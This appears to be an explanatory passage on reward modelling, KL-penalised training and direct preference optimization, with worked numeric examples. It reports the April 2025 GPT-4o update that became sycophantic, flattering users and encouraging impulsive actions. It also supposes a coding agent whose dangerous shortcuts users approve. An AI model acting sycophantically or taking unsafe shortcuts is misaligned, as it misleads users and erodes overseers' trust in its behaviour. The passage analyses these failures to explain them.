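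Developers commonly fit a reward $r$ to such judgements, often with the Bradley-Terry formula, and then train the model to increase it. The reward is only an estimate, so they add a penalty for moving away from the original model. The policy $\pi$ maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\big]-\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

where $y$ is an answer to a given request, $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. The best policy has a simple form:

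$$\pi(y)\propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}.$$

Suppose the original model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and the rarer answer earns a reward higher by 1. With $\tau=1$, training multiplies the odds of the rarer answer by $e\approx 2.7$, which raises its probability to about 0.23. With a weaker penalty, $\tau=0.2$, the same feedback multiplies the odds by $e^5\approx 148$ and raises the probability to about 0.94, so the rare answer becomes the usual one.

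The formula also works in reverse. The difference in reward between two answers must equal

$$\tau\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_1)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\right].$$

Direct preference optimization, a widely used method, puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. It then trains the policy on pairs of answers, such as drafts and their edited versions, without fitting a separate reward.

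The penalty limits how much training changes the model but doesn't correct a reward that favors the wrong behavior. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this reward, combined with other changes, had weakened the influence of the main one, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

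For example, suppose the main reward favours an honest answer over a flattering one by 1, while users' ratings favour the flattering one by 2. If the ratings get 20% of the weight, the honest answer is ahead by $0.8\times1-0.2\times2=0.4$. If they get half, the flattering answer is ahead by 0.5. With $\tau=0.2$ and an original probability of 10%, the flattering answer's probability becomes about 1% in the first case and 58% in the second. A stronger penalty of $\tau=1$ would limit it to about 15% in the second case, which is still above the original 10%.

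OpenAI's checks before the release didn't prevent this. Its automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The users' approval was poor evidence because it came from the same kind of judgement that had helped cause the problem.

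Approvals of an agent's commands would be a weak training signal for a similar reason. Suppose a coding agent takes a dangerous shortcut 10% of the time and a safe route otherwise, and each approval earns a reward of 1. If users approve 97% of safe commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones, the safe route earns only about 0.11 more on average. Even with $\tau=0.2$, training would reduce the shortcut's probability only from 10% to about 6%. If the shortcut also finished tasks faster and earned better ratings, training could make it more common. Developers would learn more from checking what a command did than from whether users approved it.
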